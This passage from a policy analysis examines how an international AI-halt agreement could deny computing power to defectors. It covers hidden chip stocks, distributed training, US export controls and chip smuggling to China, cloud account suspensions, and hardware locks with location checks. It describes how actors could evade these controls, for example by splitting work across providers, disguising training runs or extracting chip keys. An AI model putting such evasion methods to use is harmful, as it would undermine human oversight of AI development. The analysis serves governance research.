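Belfield's argument has a gap even in a race, because a system can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. He argues that supplier states should join his agreement partly because unsafe systems built elsewhere could harm them. If a defector can build an AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, that danger exists however far the defector lags behind. Relative position would matter again if members could use their own better systems to defend themselves, as they might. Scher and colleagues doubt this defence would work,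 because they expect some technologies to favour the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example. Counting chips can't settle whether better systems would protect members, which is the main point in dispute.

They also estimate how far behind the nearest competitor would be when a halt began. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and no one knows how far that is from superintelligence. A cut-off could extend the two years considerably for a competitor that still had to buy most of its chips.

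MIRI also considered a stricter plan to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A defector might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Scher and colleagues rejected this plan to preserve the safe uses of existing AI, and rely instead on inspections and on governments' willingness to intervene. Their approach leaves a much shorter breakout time, the period between a country's decision to break the agreement and its completion of a dangerous system.

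### Chips nobody has declared

Every estimate so far assumes that the defector's stock of chips is known. A defector with twice as many chips as others believe will finish its run in half the time they expect.

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to the company that owns them. The data attribute another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Much of this last group probably belongs to legitimate owners, since Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, state-supported projects, businesses and research laboratories among the owners it does not list individually. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer investigation would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

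That figure is rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the unattributed group, which had inflated the group by about a million H100-equivalents. That error was about as large as the quantity an inspector would be looking for. Ownership records also don't show where the chips are, and an American company may well keep some of its chips abroad.

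Finding the data centers is a partial check. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten had used an earlier figure of 15%, so researchers working from public sources have made quick progress, starting with the largest sites.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts of power. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Smaller sites are also far more numerous, with estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence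 agencies may do better. But if a state is actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A hidden site matters more when the agreement sets a lower limit. At the slower speed used above, 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 29 days for 10²⁵ and less than three days for 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI treaty. A lower limit gives a wider margin of safety if everyone obeys it, but a much smaller hidden stock of chips is enough to break it.

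Scher and colleagues designed their timetable for registering chips so that inspectors would arrive shortly before a cluster at the bottom of each size range could finish a prohibited run. Authorities would have to bring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, because a cluster of 10,000 would take 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, by the paper's calculation. Clusters above 1,000 would be monitored by day 10 (a cluster of 1,000 would take 12 days) and those above 100 by day 100 (a cluster of 100 would take 117 days). The smallest covered clusters, of just over 16, would have two years, which is also how long they would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 would need only a few hours, which is one reason to locate clusters that large before the treaty takes effect.

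The timetable also depends on algorithms not improving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than one chip after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if governments could do it.

### Training across many sites

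Small hidden clusters would be less worrying if they couldn't be linked to train a single model. Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centres, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. But Google has already trained versions of its Gemini model across several centres linked by its own fast network.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 each, with every site too small for satellites to find reliably. If this made the run 30% more expensive, a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford it. If the whole penalty were extra computing time, the run would take about 376 days instead of 290.

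It is uncertain whether the penalty would be that small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites evidence that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on computers spread across continents. It also cites research that cut the communication needed between chips by a factor of about 100. These models are small compared with the most advanced ones, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with those. If it does, the paper warns, within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect major training runs physically.

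Spreading a training run across many sites makes scattered chips more useful to a defector but doesn't give it any more of them, so the authority needs a reliable count of the whole stock, not just a list of large buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. This should work fairly well for chips that haven't been made yet. For the millions already sold, inspectors would have to reconstruct the trail from sales records, and smugglers' sales don't appear in public records.

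### If AI systems do the research

The table assumes steady progress, but AI systems could speed it up by taking over some of the work of improving algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects this work to be among the earlier kinds of intellectual work to be automated, and notes that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run without waiting for new hardware.

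Suppose automation lets the country with 100,000 H100s make three years' progress in one. Its efficiency then rises 27 times in a year, and the 80,000 remaining chips have almost 22 times the effective compute of the original stock. Reaching that level at the ordinary pace would take about three and a half years. The project that needed 10²⁸ FLOP at the start could now finish in under a year and a half.

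This is probably too fast for a country under a tight cut-off. Automated researchers run on chips, so every chip they occupy is unavailable for training, and they need still more to test their ideas. If large gains appear only in large experiments, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a shrinking stock of chips would hold back automated researchers just as it would human ones. But a country that already had a capable automated researcher when the cut-off began could copy it onto whatever chips it owned, without training anything new.

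Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt to begin before anyone builds such a system. In 2025 they cited experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Once AI research is automated, they argue, governments will have to control the running of AI models as well as their training. Refusing to supply new chips can't control how models are run, because the danger would come from chips the defector was already using.

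## What the United States' chip controls have achieved since 2022

The largest attempt to deny a country compute began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Four years of controls have produced some evidence of how many chips still reach China and what buyers do when they can't get enough. But the United States wasn't enforcing an AI agreement, so people designing one can learn only a limited amount from these controls.

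The controls served the United States' rivalry with China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed them in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it still cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". A Chinese company could not regain its supply of chips by training smaller models or admitting inspectors. The controls therefore can't show whether the prospect of renewed supplies would bring a party that broke an agreement back into compliance, as O'Keefe and Belfield hope.

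The rules also changed almost every year, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser, so no single policy produced the results. China is an unusually hard target because it has its own chip factories and plenty of money. A smaller state that imported all its chips would probably feel a cut-off sooner.

### Four years of changing rules

The controls of October 7, 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the United States could also tighten restrictions on companies whose governments blocked checks on how they used American products. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export rules for the US Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional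 Export Controls* (2023), which extended these rules to the slower chips that Nvidia had been selling to China in the meantime. Nvidia responded with a still weaker model, the H20, which it could legally sell there. The bureau changed the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again in December 2024.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. Countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions would get easier access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. China remained shut out, but for everyone else the rule was the closest the United States has come to proposals to supply chips in return for good conduct. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from May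 15, 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that month, so it was never tested. The formal repeal came in November 2026.

In April 2025, the US government began requiring licences for the H20 and for a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The government lifted the restrictions in July. China then restricted H20 imports, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks, which the company denied.

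On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The main one was Nvidia's H200, which is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and could send China no more than half as many of each product as they shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

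On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by announcing a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. None of the five is under an American arms embargo, but the Commerce Secretary judged that they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales in progress had 90 days to obtain licences. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also makes an exception for certain buyers with American ties, adds a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, and restricts the renting of computing to Chinese companies through foreign data centres.

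A denial authority would face the same problem that led to the five-country rule. Once some buyers in a country have passed chips on, the supplier can either keep trusting all the others or make them all ask permission. Under the rule, a hospital in São Paulo that has never resold anything now needs Washington's permission to buy chips. The department also issued the rule without prior public comment, as the law allowed. That helps to stop buyers from stocking up before new restrictions take effect, but those affected can object only afterwards.

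The frequent changes also cause problems. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that it makes planning very uncertain for supply chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Buyers face the same uncertainty. A company that has lost its supply, regained it and might lose it again has good reason to find a second supplier even while the first is still delivering.

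### 879,000 approved chips and very few deliveries

In November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licence records that seemed to show the controls collapsing. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as military-linked companies.

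But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the shipments trivial (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

Both accounts can be true, because a licence only permits a sale. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May and that none had received any. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that several of the largest orders in the committee's records, including Nvidia's for Alibaba and AMD's for a subsidiary of ByteDance, are still marked "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since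 stopped shipping H200s to China. Kessler's quoted testimony concerned H200s, so it doesn't show how many of AMD's chips left the United States, and it can't cover anything sent after July.

The reason so few chips were delivered is less clear. The conditions in the January rule may have slowed deliveries, and FDD mentions reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from its subsidy programmes. If Beijing was the main obstacle, the small number of deliveries is not evidence that US controls work.

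An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory, so delivery of 879,000 H200s would have added at least 0.9 million H100-equivalents to China's computing power. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. Counting licences as deliveries would therefore overstate China's stock by almost half. If Kessler's testimony and IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 are both correct, nearly all of those accelerators must have been models other than the H200.

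### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, smuggling would be a useful supplement to China's legal supply, while at the high end it would account for more than half of the country's AI compute.

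Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate seller and then reach a buyer in China. For the first estimate, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the adjustment for undetected smuggling. As a rough illustration, if half of the 282,000 arrived and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. If they have found 80%, it is about 176,000, and if they have found only 10%, it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's own median from this method is about 530,000.

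The median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling, a quarter, draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those figures are a sensible starting point, but chip smuggling differs from both, and the available evidence isn't enough to determine the true rate.

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal and sellers have to be visible enough to find customers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The method gives a median of about 700,000 chips through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate combines both methods and gives more weight to the allegations, which at least include specific quantities.

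Other researchers have reached similar totals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates and Epoch AI's are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its 2024 seller numbers and much of its second method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

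A fourth figure probably includes legal imports by mistake. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who believe that over a million of Nvidia's intentionally downgraded chips reached China through grey markets. But Chinese companies could buy downgraded chips openly for most of this period. Epoch AI estimates that they legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the restrictions of April 2025, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's speed at 8-bit precision, so this implies about 1.5 million H20s, which may well include the million attributed to grey markets.

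The growth in smuggling reflects worse on the controls than the total does. Epoch AI's median estimates show the number of smuggled chips rising by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their combined computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newest generation, so a customs service that only counted chips would have missed most of the increase.

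Tighter rules probably contributed to smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 restrictions were in force, and demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the United States lifted them. A denial authority should therefore expect a stricter ban to reduce the total supply of chips by less than it reduces legal sales, because some buyers will turn to smugglers.

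Smuggling of AI chips into China appears to be close to the extreme case forecast in 2023. CNAS (2023) calculated that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025 would go to China illegally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a single year's production and the second covers the accumulated stock.

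### What prosecutors have proved

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over allegations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Forkast reports that in December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper against a network accused of moving $160 million worth of chips to China, and seized over $50 million in chips and cash. In October 2026 they arrested a Californian businessman accused of shipping servers worth more than $300 million.

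Two much larger cases account for about 89% of the allegations in Epoch AI's total. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The indictment concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers, but it explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but announced no charges in their statement. By December 2026 they had also subpoenaed Nvidia, as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas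 for help in chip smuggling*.

Most of the evidence for large-scale smuggling therefore still consists of unproven allegations. If the Megaspeed chips turned up in a warehouse in Malaysia, the publicly alleged total would fall by about two-fifths.

Prosecution has also been slow. The shipments in the Californian case began in 2023. The Commerce Department started looking into Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in December 2026. The threat of prison may deter future smugglers, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 290 days on 100,000 H100s, so a defector could use smuggled chips to finish one run and start another before a case like this came to court.

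Underfunding is part of the problem. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double the $55 million the Bureau of Industry and Security had for a year of export enforcement. A denial authority could afford to spend much more on enforcement if its members took the job seriously, since even a few hundred million dollars is little compared with the value of the trade it would police.

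Even small losses that the American controls can tolerate would be too large for a halt on the MIRI treaty's terms. In one proven case, a defendant's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would take about four and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too slow to catch up with the leading developers. They would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen days.

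### What Chinese developers had to work with

Despite the smuggling, Chinese developers have far less compute than their American competitors. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, roughly a seventh of what the five largest American owners held. If the American stock has been growing 2.5 times a year, it reached China's 2025 level about two years earlier. These figures leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

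It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because American cloud companies have also spent far more on data centres. In six months, exporters applied for licences to send China 3.4 million chips, more than the country's entire stock. Some of the applications may have been speculative, and Beijing might have blocked many of the purchases. Even so, Chinese companies would very likely have held more chips if they had been free to buy them.

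Chinese companies have given differing accounts of the controls' effects. FDD reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers have struggled to improve their models for lack of advanced computing power. But CNAS cites press reports in which Chinese start-ups and chip sellers described getting restricted chips as straightforward. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unexpected in a severe shortage. These accounts may both be right, because a start-up that needs a few hundred chips can find them on the grey market, while a company that wants 100,000 in one place, with technical support from the manufacturer, can't.

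The controls have affected China's models much less than the gap in chips would suggest. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders, although China's compute was about two years behind. A developer can train a competitive model on a small part of a country's chips, and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and their rivals' products. A denial authority that takes away most of a country's computing power may therefore delay that country's best models by much less time than one would calculate from the chips alone.

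DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that got round the chip shortage through better engineering. Chatham House credits its success to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that a computer generates), rather than to the most advanced chips. But CSIS says DeepSeek used a mixture of chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled chips. If CSIS is right, DeepSeek is evidence that efficient methods can stretch a limited supply of good chips, but not that a developer can do without them. According to FDD, other companies have had to split their work across more chips and use more electricity, which raises their costs but does not necessarily stop the work.

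Until recently, Chinese chips played a small part in training AI models. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. The sample includes only models whose hardware was public, and companies have good reason to hide smuggled chips, so the true share may have been even lower. Huawei's sales in China have since come close to Nvidia's, but it is easier to sell chips for everyday use than to persuade a leading developer to train its next model on them.

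Some of the chips behind Huawei's apparent independence also came from abroad. CSIS cites allegations that the company used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. That is about twice Epoch AI's upper estimate of the number of smuggled accelerators, though Huawei's chips are slower. If the allegations are true, the biggest leak was at TSMC, which should have been the easiest place to monitor because it was a single manufacturer serving the whole world. Controls that rely on a single supplier therefore work only if that supplier knows who its customers are.

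### Did the controls slow China or speed up its independence?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. President Trump defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, Virginia Business reported. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with the developers who would buy them.

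The controls could plausibly encourage China to become independent of American chips. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to accept Huawei's weaker ones and less mature software. Once it can't buy them, its orders help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips, and its engineers fix Huawei's software as they use it. CSIS adds that Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in domestic chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

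But China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, and some of this growth would have happened anyway. China has also held back imports that the United States was willing to allow, first of H20s and then, reportedly, of H200s. This weakens the case for winning the market back through sales, since the Chinese government can tell its companies to buy Huawei chips instead.

Another possible explanation for Beijing's behaviour is that, after three years of changing restrictions, its officials have concluded that no American supplier is reliable, whatever the current rules. If so, the controls did hasten China's independence from American suppliers, and lifting them will not reverse that. An authority enforcing an AI agreement would have the same problem if it planned to bring defectors back by resuming supplies, but its first cut-off had convinced them never to depend on it again.

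Chip controls can slow a country now and strengthen it later, so both sides of the debate could be right, though they often argue as if only one could be. As an invented example, suppose controls deprive a country of a million chips a year. The unmet demand leads its own factories to make 100,000 extra chips in the first year, and that number doubles every year. By the fifth year, the factories make 1.6 million extra chips, which is more than the annual loss. The country's accumulated supply catches up in the sixth year, when it has gained 6.3 million chips and lost 6 million. If the extra production grew by only 50% a year, catching up would take until the tenth year. People who agree about every fact could therefore reasonably support the controls if they think dangerous AI is three years away, or oppose them if they think it is fifteen years away.

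On the evidence so far, the controls have almost certainly reduced the compute that Chinese developers hold, and have probably delayed their best models by months rather than years. They may plausibly have hastened China's independence in chips, but nobody has shown by how much. Huawei's rising sales don't prove this effect, because Beijing's import limits and ordinary technical progress would also increase them.

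Other data could give better evidence of the controls' effects. If the controls were driving Chinese investment, spending and output should have sped up more after October 2022 for the products they covered than for older kinds of chips that China could still import freely. If a lack of chips has held Chinese developers back, their internal records should show training runs that they postponed or made smaller, and the largest Chinese runs should have fallen further behind the American ones as chips bought before the controls took effect wore out. Comparing rental prices for the same chip inside and outside China would show how scarce it was there.

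The H200 licences could have been the most direct test of whether the controls helped Huawei grow. If several hundred thousand chips had arrived and Beijing had let companies choose freely between them and Huawei's, a fall in Huawei's orders and investment would have supported Huang. If Huawei had kept growing at the same pace, the controls would have looked less important to its rise. Hardly any chips have been delivered, so neither side has been proved wrong.

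## Cutting off computing that is already running

A defector may already have enough chips for its project, so a denial authority also needs ways to interrupt computing that has started. If the defector rents its chips, the cloud provider can close the account. If it owns them, a hardware lock could shut them down once an outside authority stops renewing their permits. In either case, depriving the data centre of electricity would stop the computing.

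Cloud providers already suspend customers routinely, but hardware locks of this kind are still at the research stage. Usually only the government of the country where a data centre stands can easily cut off its electricity, and that government may itself be the one breaking the agreement.

### Closing a cloud account

A cloud customer sends its programs and data over the internet to run on the provider's machines, so the provider can stop the work within minutes by ending the customer's jobs and disabling its login. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as possible today. It is harder for the provider to know whose work it is running and how much computing that customer has used.

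Customer identification is modelled on what banks do. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider checks who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. In one proposal the paper describes, the provider would also count each customer's chip-hours, without reading any code or data, and get a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal limit. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 29 days for a customer with 1,000 H100s. A warning at the halfway point would leave the provider two weeks to investigate and, if necessary, end the contract.

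A customer can avoid the warning by splitting its work among several providers, unless the providers pool their records. It can also disguise training as other work. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it.

A customer may keep its progress even after the provider closes its account. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and a customer that has downloaded the latest copy can continue training elsewhere. The provider should therefore freeze the customer's stored files the moment it stops the chips, although this won't help if the customer downloads a copy every night.

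Cloud companies have cut off customers for political and legal reasons, though the best-known cases did not involve training large AI models. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, with about a day's notice. Parler was back online with another provider five weeks later. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Two months later Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, following press reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. By then the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere.

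All three cut-offs were quick, but Nayara soon had its services back and the other two customers moved elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move than a website, because few providers have tens of thousands of free chips in one place, but a run that needs only 1,000 chips could move fairly easily. The Nayara case also shows that a provider may have to choose between governments. India had not joined the European sanctions, and an Indian company could ask an Indian court for help.

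### The American rule on rented computing

For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips and sold computing time to customers in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this trade in its November 2026 rule, which also requires licences for chips going to five more countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments.

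Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in restricted countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China.

A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. That makes 15,832 units per chip, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip is half as fast but each number is twice as long. TechCrunch's estimate was about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets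 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s need ten and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, just over a year for 10²⁵ and 38 days for 10²⁴. The threshold is low enough to keep a customer from training the most advanced models, but too high to enforce the limit in the MIRI treaty. A customer might also rent 750 chips at each of 20 separate data centres, for a total of 15,000. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, including those that share work over digital connections, but it is less clear whether this would cover unrelated providers linked only by a customer's own software.

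The rule requires suppliers to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the restrictions also apply when a customer in an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company.

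Chips that a data centre bought years ago can also need a licence. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the data centre needs American permission for the change of use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Unlike an ordinary export control, which ends at delivery, this one applies for as long as the chips work. Katten advises data centres to write suspension and termination rights into their customer contracts, so that they can close an account without breaching the contract.

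Even so, the rule is a slow way to stop work in progress. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the MIRI limit. A data centre that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions", and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unresolved what happens to one that applies in time but gets no licence. The threat of losing future chips should deter a company that wants to keep growing, but it won't deter one that has all the chips it needs for a last, very profitable customer. A denial authority would need the power to suspend an account before hearing the customer's appeal.

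BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate rented computing. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited much of this business, which surprised many of the companies involved. States that join an AI agreement should therefore pass laws covering computing services as well as goods before they need to cut anyone off, because a defector is otherwise likely to challenge the cutoff in court.

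### How a hardware lock would work

Closing accounts has no effect on a defector that owns its chips. A hardware lock could stop those chips if the manufacturer had built one in. In the best-known design, offline licensing, each chip needs a permit that runs out as the chip is used.

The manufacturer puts a meter, a random number generator and a public key into the chip. The denial authority keeps the matching private key, so only it can produce signatures that the public key will verify. When a chip needs a new permit, it generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. If the owner is in good standing, the authority signs a permit containing that number and an allowance of, say, 10²¹ operations. The chip checks the signature and the number, and its meter deducts each operation from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner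 supplies another permit. An old permit won't work again because its number no longer matches the chip's.

The chip doesn't have to be online, since the owner can carry the permit to it on a memory stick. The authority can cut off a hostile data centre by no longer signing its permits, without having to send it a signal.

The size of the allowance determines how much computing a defector can still do after the cut-off. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed takes 29 days to use up 10²¹ operations. Suppose the invented state's 20,000 chips have all just received new permits when it announces that it is leaving. They can still perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations between them, enough for a run 20 times larger than the MIRI treaty allows. To keep the total below 10²⁴, each permit would have to run out after about 35 hours. But then a two-day failure of the authority's computers would stop every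 compliant data centre in the world, including those that hospitals use. Monthly permits are much safer for everyone else, and they might be enough for an agreement that only prohibits runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

It also matters whether the chip stops completely. In one version of offline licensing, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence has expired still runs at 1% of its normal performance. A single slowed chip is almost useless, but 20,000 slowed H100s do the work of 200 normal ones, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months.

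The same paper describes a more thorough design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to shut down an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only half a percent of an H100, and anyone trying to remove the lock would have to disable a great many of them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cautions that commercial chip security is usually not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker, so an owner with physical possession may be able to defeat a lock.

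### Location checks and shared keys

A permit system is more useful if the authority knows where the chips are. To verify a chip's location, a server sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within that time, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Using several servers in different places gives a better estimate.

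This needs little new equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. An owner could cheat by extracting a chip's secret code and using it to answer the servers from a computer in Singapore. That might be worthwhile for one chip as an experiment, but a smuggler would have to do it for thousands.

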